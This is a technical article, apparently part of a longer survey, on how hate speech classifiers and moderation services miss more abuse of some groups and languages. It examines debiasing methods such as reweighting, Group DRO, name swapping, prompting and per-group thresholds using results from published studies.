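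| Miss rate | ToxiGen (implicit) | SBIC (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 25.1% | 8.1% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 22.4% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 42.0% | 28.1% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% (or about 54%) | 53.4% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 75.4% | 55.0% | 20.9% | 20.6% |

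OpenAI's first entry has two values because the printed miss rate of 33.2% doesn't fit the other results. Half of the ToxiGen posts were toxic, so an accuracy of 70.3% and a false positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in both implicit-hate collections than in either explicit-hate collection. These differences are much larger than the gaps between groups in the HateCheck test.

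Google's low miss rates are misleading because it also flagged 58.4% of the harmless posts in Civil Comments and 76.8% of those in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, by contrast, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless posts but missed three quarters of the toxic ones. Its AUC was 82.9%, so it ranked the posts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more of the toxic ones.

Hartmann and colleagues report a ranking metric for individual groups instead of miss rates. They compute this metric, "pinned" AUC, on a sample in which half the posts concern the group and half come from the whole collection. The following table gives the results for four groups and the two services they judged most consistent overall.

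| Pinned AUC | Women | LGBTQ+ people | Black people | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Civil Comments | 95% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Amazon, HateXplain | 86% | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Amazon, ToxiGen | 86% | 69% | 68% | 75% |
| OpenAI, Civil Comments | 79% | 72% | 73% | 74% |
| OpenAI, HateXplain | 86% | 95% | 88% | 93% |
| OpenAI, ToxiGen | 82% | 86% | 87% | 85% |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services moderated posts about women most accurately and did worse for LGBTQ+, disabled and Jewish people. The finding about women holds for most services on ToxiGen, but not everywhere. OpenAI's score for women on ToxiGen was its lowest for any of the eight groups in the audit. LGBTQ+ people had the lowest score from both services on Civil Comments and the highest from both on HateXplain. A ranking of groups from one collection may therefore reflect the posts in it as much as the service.

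Some of the samples were also small. The Civil Comments sample had 6,170 posts about women but only 130 about Latino people, of which 65 were toxic. If recall on those 65 posts were 80%, its standard error would be 5 percentage points.

Hartmann and colleagues report that most services missed an especially large share of the hate against disabled people, and that the services, particularly Microsoft's, also protected Asian and Latino people less well. They suggest that training data contain too few examples of hate against these groups. But the paper and its appendix give no table of miss rates by group, so readers can't work out how large these recall gaps were.

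### Which way does the gap run?

A recall gap can also favour a minority. If people often attack a group by name, a classifier may learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. In the score model from earlier, the threshold is 1.5, and scores average 2 for toxic posts and 0 for harmless ones. If naming a particular group adds 0.5 to a post's score, recall for that group rises from 69.1% to 84.1%, and its false positive rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. The classifier then catches a larger share of the abuse aimed at this group than at others, but it is no better at telling that abuse from harmless posts.

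Google's service was an extreme case in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues. ToxiGen has 200 toxic and 200 harmless posts about Jewish people, and Google flagged 385 of the 400. Its recall for this group was therefore at least 92.5%, compared with 64.5% for the collection as a whole. Recall alone would suggest that the service protected Jewish people very well, but it also flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts, and its pinned AUC for this group was 49%, no better than guessing.

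Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of identity terms by replacing 34 of them with terms for a dominant group. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, while "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised scores in every service, while terms for Latino people usually lowered them. If those effects carry over to abusive posts, a shared threshold will catch a larger share of the mild abuse that mentions gay people than of the mild abuse that mentions Latino people.

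The swaps changed scores more in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, probably because hateful words had already pushed the score close to its maximum. A name that raises the score may therefore increase wrongful flags more than it increases recall.

In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained the tested identity terms were hateful, as were 97% of those with terms related to Muslims. A classifier trained on similar data could do quite well by learning to react to the terms and ignore the rest of the sentence.

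This shortcut fails when abusers avoid a group's usual name. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the services' errors and sorted them by likely cause. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the causes they assigned to misses, depending on the service, and unusual names for the target made up another 8% to 15%. The services can thus flag harmless posts that mention LGBTQ+ people and also miss coded attacks on them. Recall for such a group may be higher than for other groups on a test set full of explicit abuse, but lower on one full of coded abuse.

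HateBench tests detectors on hate speech written by language models. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a 2026 replication, found that nearly every detector did badly on texts about gay people, mostly because of false positives. Perspective, for example, correctly flagged 87 texts and wrongly flagged 508. So the poor scores for this group are not evidence that detectors miss abuse of gay people.

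There are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The problem did not appear when the researchers repeated the analysis on the original study's results, so they blame their own choice of thresholds. The counts also look wrong, because even the larger of the replication's two data sets was built from only 486 texts per group, fewer than the 595 that Perspective supposedly flagged.

The same paper also compares human labels with those from GPT-5-mini, a newer American model. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are truly hateful. F1 ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. The model wrongly flagged 748 harmless texts and missed 270 hateful ones, so differences in false positives may account for much of that range.

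Some groups' names make a classifier more likely to flag a statement, but mentioning women may make it less likely. In Wang and Song's test, GLM missed hateful statements about women 1.6 percentage points more often than those about other groups and wrongly flagged harmless ones 1.2 points less often. For Black people, it missed hateful statements 0.2 points less often and wrongly flagged harmless ones 3.6 points more often. This would be expected if "Black" made GLM more likely to flag a statement and "women" made it less likely, but the evidence is weak because, with 96 harmless templates, one extra wrongful flag changes a group's rate by about one point.

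The results for women also show that the group with the lowest recall can be a large one. Women had more posts than any other group in the Civil Comments sample of the 2024 audit, and language models' training text surely mentions them more often than trans or disabled people. If women are treated as the majority group and disabled people as the minority, Hy4's recall gap is negative, because its recall is lower for women. A developer who assumed that the smallest groups always have the lowest recall would collect more examples of abuse aimed at disabled people without addressing Hy4's largest gap.

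### Gaps between languages

Groups can also differ in the language they use. A classifier that works poorly in Turkish leaves Turkish speakers exposed to more hate, whichever group the hate targets. The amount and kind of hate vary between languages, so test sentences can't easily show how much a classifier's performance differs in practice. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* therefore uses tweets from 21 September 2022. Native speakers labelled a random sample of 30,000 in each of eight languages.

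The researchers compared Perspective with popular open classifiers. Perspective's score for attacks on identity had the highest average precision in all eight languages. Average precision is calculated by ranking tweets from highest score to lowest, finding the share of hateful tweets in the ranking down to each hateful tweet, and averaging those shares. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to the overall share of hateful tweets for a random one. The last column below divides each result by that overall share.

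| Language | Hateful tweets in the sample | Average precision | Times better than a random ranking (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 90 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 200 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 60 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 60 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 4 |

Turkish is by far the worst on both measures, even though only French had a higher share of hateful tweets. The Turkish annotators agreed with each other the most, so unreliable labels are an unlikely explanation. English came only fifth by average precision, so having the most research and data does not guarantee the best result. The samples contain few hateful tweets, particularly in Portuguese and Indonesian, so small differences in the table mean little.

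GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer for each tweet, caught much of the hate only by wrongly flagging a great many other tweets. The study found particularly poor detection in the non-European languages. When Perspective closes, sites will lose the classifier that ranked best in all eight languages.

The number of human reviewers also differs between languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated how much hate speech reviewers would see, using the staff numbers that X, formerly Twitter, reported for each language in 2023. They would have seen about 25% of the hateful tweets in German but only about 1% of those in Spanish, although Perspective ranked Spanish tweets more accurately. Users wrote almost ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, and X had not hired reviewers in proportion. This recall gap came from staffing, so a platform could narrow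 it without changing the classifier.

Articles 15 and 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states. The platforms must also report their moderation staff by language. These requirements do not cover Arabic or Indonesian, and X's 2023 report gave no staff numbers for Indonesian or Turkish.

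Neither article mentions recall or asks for figures by targeted group. A platform could, for instance, report how often it reverses an automated removal after an appeal. That figure would include some wrongful flags but no missed abuse, because it covers only posts that were removed. To estimate recall in a language, the platform would have to label a random sample of the posts its system left up.

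## What have training methods done for each group?

Developers have tried to close recall gaps by giving some training examples more weight, hiding group information from the classifier, and changing how they prompt a language model. Few papers print each group's recall before and after, and those that do report sharply different results. In simulations, reweighting sometimes narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the minority's recall. On implicit hate speech, a system that gives a language model background information about the targeted group raised recall by 40 points or more for the three groups with the lowest initial recall, but by only 5 points for the group with the highest.

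### Reweighting

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. If a post has a weight of 3, an error on it costs as much in training as errors on three ordinary posts. In a widely used scheme by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, the weight depends on the post's group and label:

weight = (group's share of posts × label's share of posts) / share of posts with both that group and that label

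These weights give every group the same toxic share. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are about a minority, and 280 of those 1,000 are toxic, compared with 800 of all 10,000. These are roughly the toxic rates in Civil Comments for comments that refer to homosexual people and for comments overall. Each toxic post about the minority then gets a weight of 0.29, and each harmless one a weight of 1.28. This trains the classifier to flag less abuse of the minority, even if the developer hoped to catch more.

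Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using 3,000 rounds of simulated data. The data were numerical, and the outcome could equally represent toxicity or an illness. The minority made up 20% of each data set, and 10% of majority cases were positive.

| Positive cases in the minority | Change in minority recall | Change in majority recall | Recall gap before | Recall gap after |
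|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | +11.2 points | −2.0 points | 15.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 13.5% | −6.1 points | +2.1 points | −10.3 points | −2.1 points |

In the first row, reweighting did what its users usually want. In the second, the minority started with the higher recall, and about three quarters of the narrowing came from a drop in that recall. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have revealed the harm. The minority's recall also fell by 3.9 to 6.2 points with each of the five other kinds of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried. With a decision tree, reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points where there had been almost none.

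For a logistic regression that includes the group among its inputs and fits the data well, the effect has a simple form. Write logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)). Then for every post about a group,

new log-odds − old log-odds = logit(overall toxic share) − logit(group's toxic share)

Most posts are about the majority, so the overall share is close to the majority's, and the minority's scores change the most. In the example with 280 toxic posts, a post about the minority that had a 50% chance of being toxic would have its score lowered to 18%.

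Text classifiers don't follow this formula exactly, but they can often detect from a post's wording which group it is about. The direction of the effect also depends on the labels. If raters overlook abuse of a minority, the labels understate the share of posts about that minority that are toxic, and reweighting would raise those posts' scores and partly correct the error.

### Reweighting and Group DRO on Civil Comments

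Surana instead divided the comments into cells by identity and label and weighted each comment in inverse proportion to the size of its cell, up to a maximum weight of 50. Toxic comments about a small group therefore get large weights, whatever share of the group's comments is toxic.

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, sets the weights during training. After each batch of examples, it updates every cell's weight according to its current loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier's scores are:

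new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss)

The cells with the highest loss gain weight until the classifier improves on them, at a speed controlled by the number η. Surana set η to 0.001, so if one cell's loss is 1 higher than another's, its weight grows by 0.1% relative to the other's with each batch. Comments that mention no identity (the background) still held 83% of the weight, so this was a mild version of the method.

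Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments in three ways: ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO. Each cell below gives the results for the three methods in that order. The error gap is a group's error rate minus the background's, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Comments that mention | Test comments | Error gap (points) | BPSN AUC (%) | BNSP AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
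| White people | 276 | 19.9 / 21.7 / 20.5 | 78.0 / 88.4 / 86.6 | 94.8 / 83.0 / 85.5 |
| Black people | 146 | 16.7 / 22.8 / 14.7 | 76.4 / 82.2 / 83.9 | – |
| Muslims | 247 | 9.3 / 6.9 / 7.0 | 82.3 / 91.0 / 89.4 | – |
| Christians | 474 | 3.8 / 1.7 / 1.2 | 91.2 / 97.2 / 93.8 | 95.1 / 83.1 / 90.3 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 11.6 / – / – | 85.0 / 92.8 / 88.3 | – |
| Women | 566 | 3.6 / 4.1 / 3.8 | 88.0 / 94.0 / 89.2 | 95.4 / 85.2 / 92.6 |
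| Men | 506 | 5.1 / 5.9 / 5.9 | 86.5 / 92.5 / 88.5 | 96.4 / 85.7 / 91.4 |
| Gay and lesbian people | 129 | 16.5 / 12.6 / 13.7 | 80.1 / 91.7 / 89.6 | – |

BPSN AUC, where a low value suggests wrongful flags, rose for all eight groups under both methods. BNSP AUC, where a low value suggests missed abuse, fell for all four groups with enough toxic comments to measure it. The 95% intervals for all these changes exclude zero. A random toxic comment mentioning white people scored below a random harmless background comment about 5% of the time under ordinary training and 17% of the time after reweighting.

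Ranking within each group did not change. The two methods mostly lowered the scores of comments about these groups, both toxic and harmless, relative to the background. At a threshold that wrongly flagged the same share of background comments as before, the classifier would probably miss more abuse of the four groups. The paper reports errors and ranking but not recall, so we can't tell whether recall fell at the threshold of 0.5. The scores of background comments may have moved too. For Black people, Muslims, Jewish people, and gay and lesbian people, there is no BNSP AUC either, because the test set has fewer than 50 toxic comments about each.

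The error gaps are harder to interpret because they mix missed abuse with wrongful flags, and Surana gives no intervals for them. If the background error rate stayed the same, the rise from 19.9 to 21.7 points for white people amounts to five more misclassified comments out of 276, and the rise from 16.7 to 22.8 for Black people amounts to nine more out of 146.

BPSN AUC improved even though both methods gave very high scores to more harmless comments that mention white people. Reweighting lowered the average score of these comments from 0.21 to 0.13 but raised the share scoring above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%. Group DRO raised that share to 9.3%. One harmless comment, which said that police shoot white people about half as often as Black people, went from 0.68 to 0.99 with reweighting and to 0.98 with Group DRO. A site that removes only comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed far more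 of these harmless comments with either method.

### Can the scores still be trusted?

Some sites use a classifier's score as a measure of confidence, for example to decide which comments need a human reviewer. That works if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Surana sorted comments into 15 bins by score and measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error. The table shows how much larger this error was for each group than for the background, with 95% intervals.

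| Excess calibration error (points) | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 7.7 (6.4 to 14.4) | 23.2 (18.2 to 28.8) | 1.7 (−1.2 to 7.8) |
| Black people | 8.5 (7.7 to 18.0) | 23.0 (16.8 to 30.6) | 2.7 (−0.6 to 10.4) |
| Muslims | 6.1 (5.3 to 11.1) | 9.2 (5.8 to 13.3) | −1.4 (−3.8 to 3.7) |
| Christians | 3.2 (2.5 to 6.0) | 4.9 (2.7 to 7.5) | −0.8 (−2.1 to 1.8) |
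| Jewish people | 13.4 (9.6 to 20.5) | 16.0 (8.2 to 24.3) | 1.1 (−2.4 to 12.2) |
| Women | 2.9 (2.6 to 6.0) | 6.9 (4.7 to 9.4) | 0.7 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Men | 3.3 (3.0 to 6.6) | 8.5 (6.0 to 11.5) | 1.0 (−0.8 to 4.5) |
| Gay and lesbian people | 8.7 (7.5 to 16.6) | 15.3 (8.8 to 22.1) | −0.4 (−3.5 to 8.0) |
| Background's own error | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |

Group DRO removed the differences in calibration between groups by making the scores unreliable for everyone, which is levelling down. Part of the excess calibration error under ordinary training may come from small samples. When a bin has only a few comments, accuracy will differ from confidence by chance, and differences in either direction count as error. The largest excess is for Jewish people, who have the fewest test comments.

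Surana also tested abstention, in which the classifier leaves its least confident decisions to people. When the ordinary classifier abstained on 20% of comments, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 1.26%. The error gap fell from 9.3 points to 0.8 for Muslims and from 3.6 to 1.1 for women, and it disappeared for men. It was still 13.5 points for white people, because the classifier was confident in many of its errors. Abstention raised the error rate on the remaining comments when the classifier was trained with Group DRO.

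Giving each group its own threshold hardly helped either. Surana chose the thresholds on separate data to bring each group's error rate as close as possible to the background's. On the ordinary classifier, the error gap shrank from 19.9 points to 19.7 for white people, from 3.8 to 3.0 for Christians and from 5.1 to 4.7 for men, but grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for Muslims and from 3.6 to 4.7 for women. Surana blames the harmless comments with extreme scores, but the ordinary classifier had few of those. A more likely reason is that the classifier is poor at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones for some groups. Its AUC within comments that mention white people was only 76%, so any threshold would produce many errors. These thresholds were meant to equalize total errors, so their failure doesn't show that separate thresholds can't equalize recall.

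### Hiding the group from the classifier

Adversarial debiasing is meant to keep a classifier from using any group information. Developers add a second model, the adversary, which predicts the group from the classifier's internal representation of the text. They then adjust the representation so that it is still useful for predicting toxicity but no longer useful for predicting the group.

Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tried two versions of adversarial training in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, an early test that did not appear online until 2025. One version alternates between training the adversary and adjusting the representation until the adversary's output is close to 50%. The other trains everything at once but reverses the adversary's corrections before they reach the representation. The study used about 100,000 tweets labelled normal,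 spam, abusive or hateful. Each speaker's group was guessed from dialect, either African American English or the majority dialect, which the authors call White-aligned English.

At first the training set had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect, but a larger share of the African American English tweets were abusive. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% with the alternating version and to 80.8% with the reversing version, while the disparity between dialects hardly changed. The rise in accuracy is doubtful because another table in the paper lists the untreated model's accuracy as 81.4%.

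The adversary's results suggest that both versions' representations still contained information about the dialect. Averaged over the two dialects, its guesses were right only 26% to 28% of the time. Because there were only two options, reversing those guesses would make them right 72% to 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the untreated model.

Iftimie and Zinn then rebuilt the training set so that both dialects had the same mix of labels. Accuracy before debiasing fell to 77.7%, but debiasing now had more effect. The share of normal tweets that the model recognized as normal had been 19.9 points lower for African American English, and this gap shrank to 13.5 or 15.0 points, depending on the version. With the reversing version, wrongful "abusive" labels fell from 10.7% to 8.6% for African American English and rose from 4.9% to 5.9% for the majority dialect, so about a third of the narrowing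 came from more errors on the majority dialect. Wrongful "hateful" labels rose for both dialects.

Recall for abuse was higher for African American English from the start, by 9.8 points when the model only had to separate abusive and hateful tweets from the rest. Rebuilding the training set cut this gap to 4.9 points, and debiasing then changed it by at most 0.3 points.

### Swapping the group's name

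Another way to make the group irrelevant is to add copies of the training posts with the group's name swapped, so that "Muslims" and "Christians" appear in otherwise identical sentences. Elsafoury and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. The absolute recall gap fell from 16.0 points to 0.3 for religion and from 3.2 to 0.9 for gender, while AUC rose from 85% to 87%. However, they had also built the test set by swapping names, so it favored a model trained this way. They also deleted the directions associated with religion from the trained model's representation. The gap fell to zero, but only because the model no longer worked, with an AUC of 52%, close to guessing.

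Swapping names was less successful on real comments. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested name swapping and five other methods on BERT, using the Civil Comments dataset. With two groups, their measure is the absolute gap in recall between them.

| Training method | Gap between Black and White people | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0 points | 12.0 points |
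| Balance the groups | 10.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Balance groups and labels | 10.6 points | 7.3 points |
| Swap group names | 18.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Dropout: switch off parts of the model at random | 10.8 points | 3.5 points |
| Spread the model's attention over more words | 11.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Causal debiasing: discourage reliance on the group | 8.0 points | 10.7 points |

All six methods narrowed the gender gap, and five widened the race gap. Some of these changes are small enough to come from the random seed. Name swapping had a larger effect on the race gap in recall, which almost doubled even though changing the race named in a comment affected the model's score 84% less than before. A classifier can give the same score to sentences that differ only in the group named and still miss more abuse of one group if people attack that group in different words.

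Wang and colleagues had more success by penalizing the model's reliance on identity words. They estimated how much each word contributed to the model's decision and added that amount to the training loss. This reduced the recall gap for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. They chose the strength of the penalty from five settings by checking fairness on held-out data, which probably helped. As with the other methods, they report only the size of the gap, not each group's recall, so part of the reduction could come from lower recall for the better-served group.

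### Gains and losses by group

Maheshwari and colleagues report recall for the best- and worst-served groups. Besides Fair MixUp, they tested three other fairness methods on their hate speech tweets: adversarial training, FairGrad and INLP. FairGrad adjusts each group's weight during training according to how fairly the model currently treats that group. INLP repeatedly trains a simple classifier to predict the group, then deletes the information that classifier used. Changes from ordinary training are in brackets.

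| Method | Best-served group's recall | Worst-served group's recall | Gap | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96% | 77% | 19 points | 79% |
| Adversarial | 97% (+1) | 81% (+4) | 16 points (−3) | 76% |
| FairGrad | 95% (−1) | 78% (+1) | 17 points (−2) | 76% |
| INLP | 73% (−23) | 38% (−39) | 35 points (+16) | 67% |
| Fair MixUp | 98% (+2) | 84% (+7) | 14 points (−5) | 76% |

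The apparent success of Fair MixUp and adversarial training for both groups probably comes partly from flagging more tweets. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless tweets left unflagged, fell by 3 points, so the sum of the two fell by 6. Unless recall dropped for the groups in between, the false positive rate must have risen by at least 6 points. Worst-group recall also varied by 2 to 4 points between runs, so the gain from adversarial training may be due to chance. The worst-served group may differ from row to row.

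A fairness measure can hide a serious loss of accuracy, as it did with INLP. In a companion experiment on the same tweets, Maheshwari and colleagues compared false positive rates using differential fairness, which depends only on the ratio between the best- and worst-served groups. INLP was rated the fairest method, but its balanced accuracy was 14 points below that of ordinary training.

They found losses of this kind on all four of their data sets, which also cover photographs and psychological questionnaires. Each method lowered recall for either the best- or the worst-served group on at least one data set. They call all such cases levelling down, including some in which the worst-served group gained. On one questionnaire, for example, INLP lowered the best recall from 87% to 84% and raised the worst from 61% to 66%. When they divided people by three or more attributes at once, the methods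 mostly did no better for the worst-served group than ordinary training.

For recall, the score they propose instead is

score = α × M + (1 − α) × (B / M)

where M is the worst-served group's miss rate, B is the best-served group's, α is the user's weight, and a lower score is supposed to be fairer. They suggest α = 0.75 where errors cost some groups more or the data on disadvantaged groups are unreliable, and cite hate speech detection as an example of the latter. Where a law demands similar outcomes, they suggest 0.25.

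The first term penalizes a classifier that fails its worst-served group. The second term penalizes equal miss rates, because B / M is largest when the two rates are equal. With α = 0.5, recalls of 80% and 80% score 0.60, while recalls of 80% and 60% score 0.45, which counts as fairer. The reported scores fit this formula, so the recalls in the table are better evidence about these methods than the scores.

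### Asking a language model to be fair

A site that uses a general-purpose language model can change the prompt without any training. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), from researchers at Google, tested this with PaLM 2 on Civil Comments. With a plain prompt, the false positive rate was 1.89 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.48 times as high for comments about Jewish people. The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to be as fair as possible in general, towards religious groups, or towards one named group. These requests either left the ratio high or lowered it but made the overall ranking worse. This is unsurprising, because the model judges one comment at a time, while an error rate is measured across many comments.

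Two other approaches worked better. One trains a classifier on the language model's internal representation and penalizes it if harmless comments about two groups get different distributions of scores. The other leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small second model to correct its scores. Both target false positives, an aim the paper calls equal opportunity, and the paper doesn't report recall. A correction that lowers the scores of all comments about Muslims could make the classifier miss more of the abusive ones.

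Wang and colleagues measured recall gaps in the open model Qwen3-4B under three prompting methods: adding examples, adding an instruction to be fair, and a method called fairness imagination. All three narrowed the race gap slightly, from 13.3 points to between 11.1 and 11.9, but widened the gender gap from 3.7 points to between 5.2 and 9.2.

*When to Invoke* (2026) proposes a more selective method, which puts different groups' names into the same sentence and prompts the model again only if its answers vary too much. This should make the model's answers to such sentences more consistent, but the name-swapping result for BERT is a reason to check recall on real posts as well.

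### Consulting an agent for each community

The largest gains for poorly served groups came from giving the model relevant knowledge. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system built around the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. A moderator agent judges a post and decides whether it needs advice. If it does, the system retrieves Wikipedia pages about the targeted group and uses them to set up a community agent, which gives a second opinion before the moderator makes the final decision. For a post that wants the American South to return to how things used to be, the retrieved pages would cover slavery and segregation.

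They compared this with a plain prompt, a prompt with examples and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The test used 100 ToxiGen posts for each of six groups.

| Recall | Plain prompt | With examples | With reasoning | With community agents | Gain over plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75% | 82% | 82% | 80% | 5 points |
| Women | 45% | 43% | 59% | 71% | 26 points |
| LGBTQ+ people | 43% | 41% | 59% | 77% | 34 points |
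| Jewish people | 35% | 50% | 46% | 75% | 40 points |
| Muslims | 33% | 52% | 56% | 79% | 46 points |
| Asian people | 22% | 40% | 54% | 68% | 46 points |
| Largest pairwise gap | 53 points | 42 points | 36 points | 12 points | – |

Recall rose for every group compared with the plain prompt, and it rose most for the groups where it had been lowest, so the largest gap shrank by 41 points. The average false positive rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%. Adding examples raised average recall by 9 points but lowered it slightly for women and LGBTQ+ people.

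If about half of each group's posts were toxic, each recall has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The remaining 12-point gap could then be due to chance, but the fall from 53 points is too large to be. The test has no majority group, so we can't tell from it whether the system would also raise recall for abuse of White people or men, or by how much.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the Wikipedia pages. Without the community agents, the moderator's average recall was 35%, lower than with the plain prompt. It caught none of the hate against LGBTQ+ people, but it also flagged no harmless posts. The moderator could answer "unsure", so it may have left most difficult posts unflagged until a community agent gave a second opinion. Gajewska and colleagues did not test a community agent without the retrieved pages, which would have separated the effect of the pages from the effect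 of asking twice.

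## Can separate thresholds equalise recall, and what do they cost?

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can equalize recall by giving each group its own threshold. In the score model, this closes the gap without lowering the majority's recall, but the classifier then flags 31% of harmless posts about the minority instead of 7%. Results on real comments have been less clear-cut, partly because the system has to identify which group a post is about first.

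### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues proposed this adjustment along with equal opportunity. It leaves the classifier unchanged but bases the decision on a post's group as well as its score. The operator calculates each group's recall at every threshold on a sample of labelled posts, then picks thresholds that give every group the same recall. If recall changes smoothly with the threshold, the operator can equalise it at any level.

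In the score model, the majority's recall is 69.1% at the shared threshold of 1.5, and the minority's recall reaches that level at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose there are 100 toxic and 900 harmless posts about the minority.

| Minority's threshold | Minority recall | Minority false positive rate | Toxic posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (shared) | 30.9% | 6.7% | 31 | 60 |
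| 0.5 (its own) | 69.1% | 30.9% | 69 | 278 |

The classifier catches 38 more toxic posts about the minority but wrongly flags 218 more harmless ones, almost six for each extra catch. Of the flagged posts about the minority, 20% are now toxic, down from 34%. Nothing changes for posts about the majority. Lowering the shared threshold to 0.5 would catch just as many toxic posts about the minority, but it would also flag about 2,200 more of the 9,000 harmless posts about the majority and leave a recall gap of 24 points. Separate thresholds therefore add far fewer wrong flags overall, but all of them fall on posts about the minority.

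Equal recall doesn't determine how high recall should be. With 1,000 toxic and 9,000 harmless posts about the majority, all of these pairs close the gap:

| Majority's threshold | Minority's threshold | Recall for both | Majority false positive rate | Minority false positive rate | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 1,218 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 15.9% | 898 |
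| 2.5 | 1.5 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 6.7% | 877 |

The last pair of thresholds is levelling down, because the minority keeps its old threshold and the majority loses more than half its recall. It also produces the fewest errors, so software that minimises total errors would select it over the other two. An operator who wants to protect the minority better has to set the software to weight missed toxic posts more heavily than wrongful flags, or to rule out lowering any group's recall.

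Hardt and colleagues argue that their criteria shift the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve the predictions. That makes sense for a lender, who loses money on bad loans. On a discussion site, much of the burden falls on people whose harmless posts are removed, so the operator has less reason to build a better classifier.

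### When false positive rates have to match too

Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, and one threshold per group may not be enough to equalise both these and recall. A group's ROC curve plots its recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. Fixed thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only at a point where the groups' curves meet.

Sometimes the two groups' curves are identical. In the version of the score model where harmless posts about the minority average −1, a threshold of 1.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority gives both groups a recall of 69.1% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. The minority's false positive rate rises from 0.6%, but only to the majority's level. Closing the recall gap adds far fewer false positives when the classifier ranks both groups' posts equally well, so an operator should check this before choosing thresholds.

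In the main version of the model, the classifier is worse at ranking posts about the minority, and the two groups' ROC curves meet only where it flags everything or nothing. Hardt and colleagues equalise both rates by adding random decisions for the better-served group. To match the minority's recall of 69.1% and false positive rate of 30.9%, the system could flag every post about the majority that scores above 2.27, leave up every post below −0.27, and flip a fair coin for the rest, which make up 59% of all posts about the majority. Recall for the majority would still be 69.1%, but the system would flag about 2,200 more harmless posts.

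The operator could choose another point on the minority's curve, but the majority's results can't be better than the minority's. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive to build a classifier that works for everyone. *OxonFair* strongly recommends against enforcing equalized odds in practice. In its example, which compares men and women in census data, the worst-served group lost a lot of recall for a small drop in false positives, and the better-served group did worse on both. Random decisions can also give two identical posts different outcomes, which a moderator would struggle to explain to their authors.

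### Results on real text

Baldini and colleagues applied the equalized-odds adjustment to toxicity classifiers in 2021. Their version changes some of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions at random, and they point out that it cannot trade a small remaining gap for better accuracy. A second method, which adjusts the scores, can. In one case involving religion, it halved the equalized-odds difference and lowered accuracy by only 2%.

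*OxonFair* tested separate thresholds in 2024, aiming for equal recall rather than the equal total errors that Surana's thresholds aimed for. The researchers trained BERT to predict both toxicity and the group. They then chose thresholds that kept the recall gap below 5 points on held-out data, and within that limit they tried maximising different measures, including accuracy and balanced accuracy. Finally, they measured the gap again on a test set.

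The table shows results for comments that mention Black or Asian people, and for comments that mention Christianity, Islam or another religion. *OxonFair* doesn't list recall or false positive rates, but they can be calculated from its accuracy, balanced accuracy and counts of toxic comments.

| Thresholds | Race: gap | Race: overall recall | Race: false positive rate | Religion: gap | Religion: overall recall | Religion: false positive rate |
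|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
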